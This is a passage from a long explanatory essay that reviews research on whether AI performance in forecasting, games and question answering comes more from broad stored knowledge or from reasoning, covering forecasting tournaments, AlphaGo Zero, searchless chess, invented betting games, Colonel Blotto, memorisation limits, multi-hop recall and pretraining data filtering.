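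Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test with the models on 26 new projects. The correlations were somewhat lower, and the models' ranking correlated only moderately with the first one (0.54). The paper, dated February 2026, is marked as a draft, but the University of Michigan has since published the findings in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*.

### Did the better forecasters know more or reason better?

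Csaszar and colleagues then compared the forecasting accuracy of 19 models with their scores on existing tests. These included MMLU-Pro, which they treat as a test of broad factual knowledge, and Humanity's Last Exam, which they treat as a test of expert reasoning. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam accounted for about 32% of the differences in accuracy between models, and scores on MMLU-Pro for 4%. They conclude that foresight depends more on connecting ideas across fields than on knowing facts.

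If this is right, it is direct evidence against the case for breadth, but I don't think the tests are enough to establish it. Humanity's Last Exam asks doctorate-level questions, so answering them takes a great deal of specialist knowledge, as the draft acknowledges. MMLU-Pro also requires some reasoning. The result could equally mean that deep, obscure knowledge helps and textbook knowledge doesn't.

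MMLU-Pro also barely separates the stronger models. Twelve of the 19 scored between 83% and 88% on it, while their scores on Humanity's Last Exam ran from about 11% to 27%. This is the range restriction problem again, so MMLU-Pro could fail to predict which of them forecasts best even if knowledge matters a lot.

The sample has only nineteen models, and five are versions of GPT-5, so they are hardly independent. A score one standard deviation higher on Humanity's Last Exam was associated with a forecasting correlation 0.084 higher, compared with 0.029 higher for MMLU-Pro. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.03, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

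Some details do support the researchers' interpretation. The two Claude models had the highest MMLU-Pro scores but finished near the bottom of the language models. Among the weaker models, whose MMLU-Pro scores vary widely, a small version of Google's Gemma beat a larger version with a much higher score.

Comparing versions of one model isolates reasoning better, because much of the knowledge stays the same. xAI's Grok 4 Fast did far better with its reasoning mode on than off, but DeepSeek's reasoning version ranked the projects less accurately than its ordinary version. GPT-5 scored 18% on Humanity's Last Exam with low reasoning effort and 27% with high effort, a difference of about one standard deviation. The 19-model pattern therefore predicts a forecasting gain of about 0.08, but the actual difference between the two settings was at most 0.04. With only 30 projects, this result neither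 supports nor refutes the pattern.

### More news and more thinking time

Other researchers have changed how much news a model gets. *AIA Forecaster* did this on 76 market questions, with and without the market price, and gives these Brier scores:

| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| No market price | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| Market price shown | 0.103 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. Even with no news and no price, this model scored far better than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. A strong model's stored knowledge and reasoning therefore help it forecast, unlike those of ForecastBench's basic models. Search cut the error by about 27% in both rows. *AIA Forecaster* argues that earlier studies found no benefit from search partly because they showed the model the price, which already summarises the news. But in its own table, search helps almost as much when the model is shown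 the price.

Its other explanation is more convincing. On the full set of ForecastBench questions, search improved the score from 0.123 to 0.114 when the model could read a result and decide what to look for next. With a weaker search engine and three queries fixed in advance, the score was 0.122. So the benefit of search depends a good deal on the searcher's judgement. However, the questions were all about past events, and even one or two leaked articles revealing the outcomes would exaggerate the gains.

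Live results from the 2026 World Cup are more modest. Schröder (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, had seven models forecast all 104 matches with and without web search, and search improved the Brier score by only 0.023. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCup Arena*, found that six models did well when one team was much stronger and badly in the most evenly matched games, even though those games had the most information available. Even extensive information about two equally good teams does not let anyone predict which will win.

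*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that more news made some forecasts worse, because models relied on rumours, gave too much weight to the latest story, or strayed from the question's definition of a term. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), researchers removed one article at a time and compared the change in a small model's forecast with the change in its written reasoning. The correlation was only 0.215, so a model's explanation is a poor guide to which news it used, and therefore to whether it won through knowledge or judgement.

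*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high reasoning effort on 90 questions from Polymarket. A plain version that thought and searched as it liked was markedly less accurate at low effort. Accuracy fell much less in a version that had to break each question into parts and look for evidence on each. At medium and high effort, this version was more accurate than the plain one and used far fewer searches. So a good method can replace some thinking time and reading, which is consistent with the finding that an hour-long lesson improved the human volunteers' forecasts.

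These experiments don't allow a direct comparison between the benefits of news and reasoning, because a model allowed to reason more can also search more. The benefit of search is better measured, but it depends on how the model searches, which is part of reasoning.

### Breadth, speed and judgement

Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a human forecaster who works with Preseen, credits the AI's success mainly to speed. He thinks AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, but that an AI needs judgement less because it can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's electoral board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

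Reading Amharic is a good example of broad knowledge, and few superforecasters can do it. The system still had to look up the results, which weren't in its memory. Because of its broad knowledge, it knew where to look and could understand what it found, but a person with a translator and a spare week could have done the same.

*AIA Forecaster* found that language models give probabilities too close to 50% even when they have strong evidence, and that a model asked to weigh up several forecasts gives too much weight to the most unusual one. Taking a simple average worked better, as did using a formula to move the final answer away from 50%. Human experts also have trouble beating simple formulas.

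The Kickstarter test points the other way, since nobody could search and the models still did better than most of the humans. But those humans were managers and investors without a record of accurate forecasting, and the models could draw on what they had learned in training about gadgets and crowdfunding. The test therefore rules out faster research as an explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of knowledge from that of judgement.

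AI systems were trained on thousands of times more text than any superforecaster has read, yet their forecasting scores are only roughly level with superforecasters' scores. If broad knowledge were worth a great deal in forecasting, these systems should have been far ahead years ago, when they already had broader knowledge than any person but forecast worse than superforecasters. Their recent gains came with better models and better research methods.

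Any one system's lead also seems short-lived. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ordinary models are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters, and FutureSearch, another start-up, offers a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars. Csaszar and colleagues expect that once everyone can buy good predictions, the advantage will go to whoever has private data, asks better questions or can act on the answers sooner.

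## Knowledge and calculation in game-playing machines

Researchers can separate knowledge from reasoning more cleanly in game-playing programs than in forecasting systems, because they can switch off a program's calculation and see how well it plays from stored knowledge alone.

A chess program looks ahead by trying its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means checking 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences, and looking three ahead means checking 729 million. Programs can't follow every line to the end of the game, so they stop at some point and use an evaluation function to estimate who is winning. Looking ahead is calculation, while the evaluation function contains the program's knowledge. A program with a perfect evaluation function would only need to look one move ahead, and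 one with unlimited time would need no knowledge beyond the rules.

Real programs use both knowledge and calculation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17, then the strongest chess program. Stockfish saves time by dropping a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already examined, and a neural network helps it score positions.

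### Go without human games

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. Its training had begun with the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. At each turn, a neural network guided a search through 1,600 simulated lines of play, and the search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choice and the winner of the game. The network thus stored knowledge gained through calculation, which made later searches more effective by giving them better initial guesses.

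After three days of training by self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. This score understates the value of human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, which Silver and colleagues credit with about 1,200 Elo points. For a fairer comparison, they trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

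AlphaGo Zero still needed a great deal of knowledge, but it produced its own by playing 4.9 million games against itself. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use and later played new ones more often. It also needed calculation, since a larger version had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds per move but only 3,055 when it played the network's first choice without looking ahead. Even at the lower rating, it was nearly as strong as the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion with the help of search.

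### Chess without looking ahead

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a program can play chess from stored knowledge. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move for a twentieth of a second. This produced 15 billion evaluations, which would take a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a network to predict these evaluations and had it play the move it rated highest, without looking ahead.

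The network reached a rating of 2,895 against people at fast chess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorising positions, because almost every game soon reaches one that wasn't in the training data. The researchers did let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves in overwhelmingly winning positions, where the network tended to switch between plans. Against other programs its rating was only 2,299. Programs may take more advantage of its occasional tactical mistakes than people do, and they don't resign when they are losing. The two ratings may also not be comparable, since few people on the site where it played compete against programs.

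Ruoss and colleagues also tested two programs descended from AlphaGo Zero, with and without search:

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Leela's network without search was almost as strong as AlphaZero with search, so better knowledge can replace a lot of calculation. But search added 478 points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela, so the program with better knowledge gained nearly as much from calculation. The effects of knowledge and calculation roughly add up here, as the effects of knowledge and ability seem to in people, although two programs are a small sample.

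All of this knowledge is deep but narrow. The searchless network contains a compressed version of Stockfish's chess calculations, and it would be useless at draughts.

### Trading training for thinking time

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training can replace calculation during play. Jones used self-play to train about 200 networks on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training computation let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computation per move. For example, a program that had needed to examine 150 positions before each move would need to examine only ten. Training happens once, but calculation is repeated at every move, so extra training saves computation overall for a program that will play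 many games.

Jones was surprised that thinking during a game and training beforehand could replace each other in such similar amounts, since he had expected thinking to need much less computing. He explains the difference between them by saying that a program thinking during a game has to solve only the current position, whereas training has to prepare it for every position that might come up. An AI trained on everything published has prepared for a vast number of questions, but its opponents can spend all their thinking time on the conflict they are in.

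Jones also found that a program with twice as much computing as its opponent wins about two games in three. He points out that the result would be the same in a lottery where each player draws one random number per unit of computing and the highest number wins. In that lottery, a player with ten times as many draws as the opponent wins ten times in eleven. In Hex, more computing brought steady gains, with no sudden jump, until a program played perfectly. Jones doesn't claim that other games follow the same pattern.

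### Language models at familiar games

Language models, unlike the chess program Stockfish, have been trained on chess manuals, poker guides and game theory textbooks, but this didn't make the early ones good at chess. Ruoss and colleagues rated a version of GPT-3.5 at 1,755 against other programs, and Stockfish at 2,713 when it had a twentieth of a second per move. With a gap that large, the weaker player would be expected to score about one point in 250 games. They left out GPT-4 because it had struggled to finish a game without making illegal moves in an earlier test. Both models are long out of date, so these results don't show how well current models play, but they are evidence that a model can be trained on a great deal of writing about a game and still play it far worse than a program built only to play it.

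Poker adds hidden cards and bluffing. Programs built for it, such as Libratus, have beaten top professionals. But when a language model does well at a famous game like poker, it may be relying on published advice it has memorized.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, tried to limit this problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by cheating. They entered small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments against well-known strategies such as Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's last move. They also varied the chance that a match would end after each round. The models were almost never eliminated, and Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models must have been reasoning. This is only partly convincing, because textbooks explain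 how to play against Tit for Tat and why cooperation is less worthwhile when a match is likely to end soon.

### Games nobody had played before

Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, avoided the problem by having a program invent two-player betting games. One uses eight cards, and each player gets three cards and ten chips. Between betting rounds, a player can peek at one of the opponent's cards but has a 50% chance of losing a chip for doing so. If either player holds a pair, both must choose at the same time between "Press", "Hold" and "Bluff". At the end, a pair of jacks adds three points to a hand and each king subtracts three. No strategy guide exists for such a game, so a model has to work out how to play from the rulebook.

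Shadarevian and colleagues chose 50 varied games and had twelve language models play 40,412 matches against each other. The models played each deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither could benefit from better cards. They had no memory of earlier deals and no access to their opponent's identity.

GPT-6 Astra came first with +0.72 chips per game, though its lead over GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models was too small to be sure of. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, came last with −2.56. The gap between first and last is about 3.3, but this counts both the winner's gain and the loser's loss, so GPT-6 Astra would be expected to take about 1.6 chips from Llama in each game. Llama was also far behind the other models, which were all within about 1.3 of first place.

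Stronger models gained most in games where the best move depended on what would happen later in the deal. On the eight hardest games, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as large as on all fifty. But Shadarevian and colleagues chose those eight with a formula fitted partly to the models' results, and those games also had larger payoffs. After they adjusted for payoff size, the ratio was 1.35.

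A model can't have memorised solutions to new games, but it could still use general knowledge about betting. After accounting for the games' complexity, Shadarevian and colleagues found that the stronger models' lead was no larger in games that resembled poker, so familiarity with poker probably doesn't explain the ranking. They also built six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a contract negotiation. The models' overall ranking on these six games had a correlation of 0.95 with their ranking on the betting games. The stronger models therefore seem to have a general skill at working out unfamiliar games. All twelve models were trained on far more text than any person has read, yet the weaker ones often called bets with bad hands.

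Knowing the theory could even be a disadvantage. In one three-card game, GPT-6 Astra worked out the equilibrium strategy, which involves often bluffing with the jack. Llama called with the queen every time, so GPT-6 Astra lost six chips on each bluff. A player who knew Llama's habits would not have bluffed.

### An opponent's plan and extra thinking

Shadarevian and colleagues also measured how much such knowledge helps. Three language models wrote programs with complete strategies for 20 of the games, and other models played against these programs. Some players received the program's full strategy along with the rulebook, while others played the same deals without the strategy. In a separate experiment, the researchers set models' thinking effort to either low or high. The table shows the average gain in chips per game, with 95% intervals in brackets.

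| Model | Told the opponent's strategy | High instead of low thinking effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.87 (0.27 to 1.53) | 0.19 (0.00 to 0.36) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 (−0.23 to 2.08) | 0.37 (−0.31 to 1.21) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.45 (−0.55 to 1.53) | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 0.53 (0.40 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 0.06 (−1.83 to 2.00) |

Across the three models tested, knowing the opponent's strategy improved results by 0.72 chips per game (0.19 to 1.30). More thinking helped in all four model families, but the gain was statistically significant only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that result comes from just three games.

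In the two models that took both tests, knowing the opponent's strategy helped more than extra thinking did. This doesn't establish that secrets are worth more than reasoning, because the experiments used different games and opponents, and most of the intervals are wide. The thinking experiment also compared some thinking with more, whereas the other compared no knowledge of the opponent's strategy with complete knowledge of a strategy the opponent couldn't change, which real spies rarely get.

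The value of the secret also depends on how badly the opponent plays, since no reply can beat an equilibrium strategy on average. Some of the programs were far from equilibrium. Four of the 40 that the model Gemma wrote always took the first available option, because the researchers couldn't read its attempts at a better strategy.

Using a secret also takes reasoning. For five games, the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible replies to each opposing program, so they scored each model from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Learning the opponent's strategy raised GPT-5.4 from 0.81 to 1.02 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.71 to 1.01, where scores slightly above 1 are due to chance. Llama scored 0.53 either way, so it apparently couldn't use the opponent's complete plan to choose better moves in these games. Across all 20 games, however, the researchers found no clear evidence that stronger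 models benefited more.

### Playing against a perfect opponent

The researchers solved 27 of the 50 games, which let them test models against a specialised opponent that nobody can beat on average. The five frontier models roughly broke even, with an average loss of 0.004 chips per deal (the interval runs from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28). The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. At least in small betting games, the best general-purpose models can play about evenly against an exact solution. Most of the remaining games were too large to solve, and these include most of the games where the models differed most.

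Breaking even doesn't prove that a model plays the equilibrium. In the two-site game, even the predictable plan of always attacking A does as well as any other against the defender's best plan. An equilibrium player often has to choose at random, but the strongest frontier models nearly always gave the same answer when the researchers repeated a question ten times. An opponent who noticed could win about 0.06 chips per deal from the top models on average, and about 0.02 from GPT-6 Astra. These losses are very small, but predictability might lead to much larger ones in other games.

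### People against models at Colonel Blotto

One such game is Colonel Blotto, which theorists have studied since 1921. Two players divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament of a version in which two election candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever wins more states wins the match. Every entry played every other entry once.

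In a tournament with 207 entries from people and 207 from language models, people took all of the top ten places and won an average of 4.63 states per match, compared with 4.37 for the models. The models relied heavily on obvious numbers. About 85% of their allocations ended in 0, 1 or 2, and they often sent around 11 trips to a state, which is close to an equal split. The most consistent human entry, which won the first two tournaments and came fourth in this one, sent 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13 trips. Its 21s beat anyone who chose a round 20, and its 3s and 4 won states that others had abandoned.

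However, the models' average includes some very weak ones, such as a version of Llama with only a billion weights. The published scores imply that the average human entry earned about 238 points out of a possible 413. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, xAI's Grok 4 averaged 291 and OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 277. The best models of 2025 therefore beat the typical volunteer but lost to the best volunteers. More than half of the volunteers had backgrounds in mathematics, computing or natural science, so they probably scored higher than most people would.

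The required answer format also put the nine numbers before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason before it answers had to choose its numbers before explaining them. A version of the Chinese model Kimi K2 built to think at length averaged 210 points, while an ordinary version averaged 129. The two versions presumably had similar knowledge, so the gap suggests that reasoning made a large difference.

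More steps of reasoning didn't always help, though. Dagaev and colleagues treated a nearly equal split as level 0. A player who expects equal splits can give up one state and send slightly more trips to the other eight, which is level 1. Each further level responds to the one before it by giving up another state, so level 4 concentrates on the five states needed to win. Level 4 entries earned 34 to 44 points more than level 0 entries, while levels 1 to 3 had no clear advantage. Entries that went further, leaving only four strong states, had at best a weak advantage in one of the three tournaments.

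These levels describe the shape of an entry and don't show how its author reached it. An author could pick five strong states on a hunch or settle on an equal split after an hour of thought. The result shows that an extra step of reasoning helps only if it leads to a plan that beats what opponents actually do.

### Outside the rules

In all of these games, both players know every possible move, so broad knowledge can't reveal an option that the opponent has never heard of, like the third site in the engineering manual. Revealing such options might be the most valuable use of broad knowledge, so evidence from games may understate its value.

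Fixed rules also let AlphaGo Zero learn without human games. A computer can simulate Go exactly, so the program could play itself as many times as it needed, which was 4.9 million games in one training run. People can't repeat a real war to test different plans, and a simulated war is only as good as its designers' assumptions. An AI preparing for a real conflict would therefore have to rely much more on records of past ones.

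Finally, games usually give both sides equal resources. In the election game, a player with 180 trips instead of 100 could send 20 to every state and beat any opponent with 100, because the opponent would need 105 to win five states. The player could do this without knowing anything about the opponent or thinking ahead.

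## Experiments on what language models know and how they reason

Designers of a chess program can turn off its search to measure how well it plays from stored knowledge alone. Researchers can't separate knowledge from reasoning this way in a language model, because the same weights hold both. They can still estimate how much information the weights hold, remove a subject from the training data, or make a model answer without writing out its reasoning.

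### How much the weights can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can only memorise them. Each string had 64 tokens picked from a list of 2,048 (2¹¹), so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. As the researchers added strings, the models memorised more until they reached a limit. For a model with 6.9 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), the limit was about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 strings. Across models, it was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

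At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for its Llama 3 models, takes up about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token, so the weights could hold less than 1% of it uncompressed. But text compresses well. A model that has learned English spelling doesn't have to store it again with every sentence, and it only has to store a fact once even if a thousand pages repeat it. Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at around 7 terabytes, or less than half a byte per token, which makes sense only if the text is heavily compressed. By that figure, the weights could hold about 6% of the training set.

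These calculations are rough. The models trained on random strings had at most about 20 million parameters, so applying the result to a trillion-parameter model means extrapolating by a factor of 50,000. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar test with random labels on another family of small models, which stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 450 gigabytes would fall to 100.

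Even so, a model can store a great many facts. Li (2026) calculates in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that a university's founding year takes about 9 bits if it could be any of 500 years. At that rate, 3.6 trillion bits would hold 400 billion founding years, though the model also has to store which university goes with which year, and it needs space for grammar and skills. Li cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes through the data.

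Running out of space to memorise text may even help a model to reason. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then retained less of each passage and began to learn general patterns. With enough text, they could complete passages from their training data hardly more often than passages they had never seen. So an AI trained on nearly everything published probably remembers little of it word for word, but the quantity of text may be why it learned anything more general.

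### Rare facts

Li, of the start-up Pine AI, wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity and tested 201 models on them. The hardest levels include questions about the founding years of little-known institutions and the research topics of rarely cited computer scientists. Among models whose size is public, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 16 percentage points. GPT-5.5 got 83% overall, but the best models got only 22% to 28% on the most obscure questions, and some of their correct answers were lucky guesses.

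Models of a given size have become much better at reasoning, but they don't seem to store more facts. Li compared 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that, at equal size, scores on factual questions rose by 0.13 points per month, an increase that could be due to chance. If facts had compressed as well as reasoning skills, the gain would have been about 1.3 points per month. One weakness is that Li sorted the questions by which models could answer them, and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This makes size look more important than it is, although it shouldn't affect the trend over time as much.

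A model can, however, answer wrongly even when it has stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers gave each model the original text up to the answer and counted the fact as stored if the model could fill in the rest. They then asked about the same fact in four ways, without the surrounding text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them reliably.

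Obscure facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages, compared with 99.5% from the most visited. But it could directly recall only 63% of the obscure facts it had stored, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Wikipedia is probably a best case, since developers sample it heavily in training. A paragraph of context can also make an answer easier to guess.

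Thinking let models built for reasoning recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall immediately, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. Li likewise found that thinking helped most on questions of medium difficulty and not at all on the most obscure ones. This makes it harder to isolate reasoning by giving the same model more time. A model that thinks for longer also remembers more, so an improvement could come from better recall or better reasoning.

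For someone relying on an AI's knowledge, a false answer can be worse than no answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. The best score at launch was 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. By autumn 2026 it was 54, even though a new version of the test had dropped questions that had become too easy.

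In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the model with the most right answers didn't get the best score, because the score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly but scored only 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score, 54, and gave a wrong answer on just 11% of the questions it didn't get right, which works out to about 59% right and 5% wrong. A planner who can't check the answers might well prefer Gemini, even though it answered fewer questions correctly.

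### Joining facts from separate documents

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go numb in the cold, tend to have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, based only on published work. An AI that has read everything could in principle make such connections across all of science.

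But a model that has two facts in its weights can't necessarily join them. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails questions that start from B. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. The problem has since shrunk. Calderon and colleagues found that, on facts GPT-5 had stored, it answered 83% of questions correctly in the original direction and 74% in reverse, and thinking cut the gap to about 2 points. Models also did equally well in both directions when they could choose from a list, which suggests that the link is in the weights but is hard to recall when the question is reversed.

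*Connecting the Dots*, by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2024), reported more encouraging results. They trained a model on the distances between a city identified only by a number and various familiar cities, with one distance per document. No document named the city, yet the model could afterwards say that it was Paris and answer questions about its food. It did this without writing out its reasoning or seeing the distances again. However, this kind of inference was unreliable, especially with smaller models or more complicated patterns.

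Much of the later work uses two-step questions. Suppose a model has learned from one document that Maria's teacher was Jan, and from another that Jan was born in Gdańsk. To answer where Maria's teacher was born, it has to identify Jan first and then retrieve his birthplace. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises studies in which models had learned both facts and still failed, often because they identified the linking person but didn't use him in later processing. A model passes each token through a fixed series of layers. If it identifies Jan in a late layer, it may already be past the layers where it could have retrieved his birthplace.

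In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used an artificial collection of facts to test whether a model can combine two facts it knows. The training text included two-step questions, but none that went through the people who linked the two facts in the test questions. A standard transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, could answer almost none of the test questions. They then designed a network that runs through its layers twice and feeds the linking person back in at the start of the second pass. Two of its three versions answered almost perfectly when trained only to give the answer. When trained to predict every token, as real language models are, the network improved and then got worse, even though it could still recall both facts.

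Larger models also struggle with this. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, that read three people's birth years and three statements, each saying that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three. The models had to give the birth year of one of these other people. All the facts they needed were in the text, so they didn't have to remember any. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The best models were right about half the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

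Today's leading models may be able to do this. They are much larger, and *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) notes that commercial chatbots often combine facts from their training in ordinary conversation. They can also write out an intermediate step, such as "Maria's teacher was Jan", and continue from it, which sends Jan's name back through all the layers. Zhang and Chen's network does something similar internally.

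Writing out each step takes time, though, which limits how much a model can gain from broad knowledge. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs. If a model spent 1,000 tokens considering each pair, it would produce 500 trillion tokens, over thirty times as many as Llama 3's training set. It would therefore have to consider only the promising pairs, as Swanson did, and choosing them takes judgement. The most valuable connections are also the ones nobody has written about, and Zhang and Chen's standard transformer failed on connections of this kind.

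### Removing one subject

If a model's abilities depended on broad knowledge, removing a large subject from its training should make it worse at other things. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to dangerous biology from some of the training sets. They wanted to make open models, which anyone can download and modify, safer to release.

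The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. A less strict version used a second program to check some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with filtered data trained on some of the remaining text more than once.

On the usual multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, picking the longest answer every time scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. So to measure what the filtered models had lost, O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also tried a version in which the model judged each answer separately instead of comparing them. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance.

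The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on predicting how a passage would end, everyday physical common sense, and general knowledge outside biology. This is good evidence that a model can lack knowledge of one subject and keep its general abilities. It doesn't show that a model could lack knowledge of most subjects, since the filter left in over 90% of the documents. The tests of general ability were also fairly easy, and these small models weren't strong reasoners, so the filter could have damaged more advanced reasoning without affecting the scores.

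The missing knowledge was hard to restore by training, even with 10,000 steps on some 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. But the filtered models could use such information as soon as it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered them well when given the relevant abstract.

Those questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract at hand, so answering them depended more on finding and reading the right abstract than on reasoning. The result suggests that stored knowledge gives little advantage over an opponent who knows which page to look up and has access to it. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about misuse. If a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model adds little.

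O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods by training models on altered biology papers. This worked no better than filtering, and it often increased the models' knowledge of real biology. An opponent might therefore find it harder than expected to mislead an AI by publishing false documents, although the researchers suspect that their altered papers didn't present a coherent set of false beliefs.

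### Reasoning with little knowledge

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, would like to remove much more of a model's knowledge. *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits* quotes his description of a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters "that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". It would know how to solve problems and would look up most facts.

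Karpathy thinks that too much memory can mislead a model. Willison (2025) quotes his account of working on nanochat, a program he had written in an unusual way. AI assistants kept misunderstanding the code because they remembered how people on the internet usually write such programs. This resembles the card game in which GPT-6 Astra followed standard bluffing strategy and lost because its opponent called every time. In both cases, a better reasoner with the same memory could have noticed that the situation was unusual.

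thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubts both that knowledge gets in the way and that anyone can separate it cleanly from intelligence. The blogger imagines a version of himself who is just as clever but knows far less, and thinks that this person would in practice be rather dumb, as the young often are.

Small models trained mainly to reason can do it well while knowing relatively little. Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, had 14 billion parameters and learned largely from artificial exercises. It beat GPT-4o on competition mathematics, by 80% to 75%, but answered only 3% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, compared with GPT-4o's 39%. Part of that gap exists because Microsoft trained Phi-4 to decline questions when it was unsure. This approach should also work best in mathematics, because a problem usually comes with all the information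 needed to solve it, as few real conflicts do.

Other models have broad knowledge but weaker reasoning. On Li's questions, GPT-4.1 scored 77.2% and GPT-5 Pro scored 77.0%, so the two apparently know about the same number of facts. But GPT-5 Pro is far better at hard problems, and that difference must come from something else. OpenAI didn't train GPT-4.1 to think before it answers. Scores like these are inexact, since a model that often declines to answer will seem to know less than it does.

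Models' knowledge hasn't broadened much over time either. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and a year later GPT-5.5 scored only about 5 points higher on Li's questions. Broader knowledge can therefore explain little of bots' improvement relative to Metaculus's professional forecasters over roughly the same period.

An AI with access to published research can still miss much of what experts conclude from it. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents use research tools to answer medical questions, and a program compares their conclusions with those of 185 recent expert reviews. The best system in September 2026 was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which has broad knowledge and strong reasoning. On average, 44% of its claims matched the review, and it covered 45% of the review's conclusions. The fair target is somewhat below 100%, because two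 teams of experts might not agree perfectly either.

### Models that have read only old books

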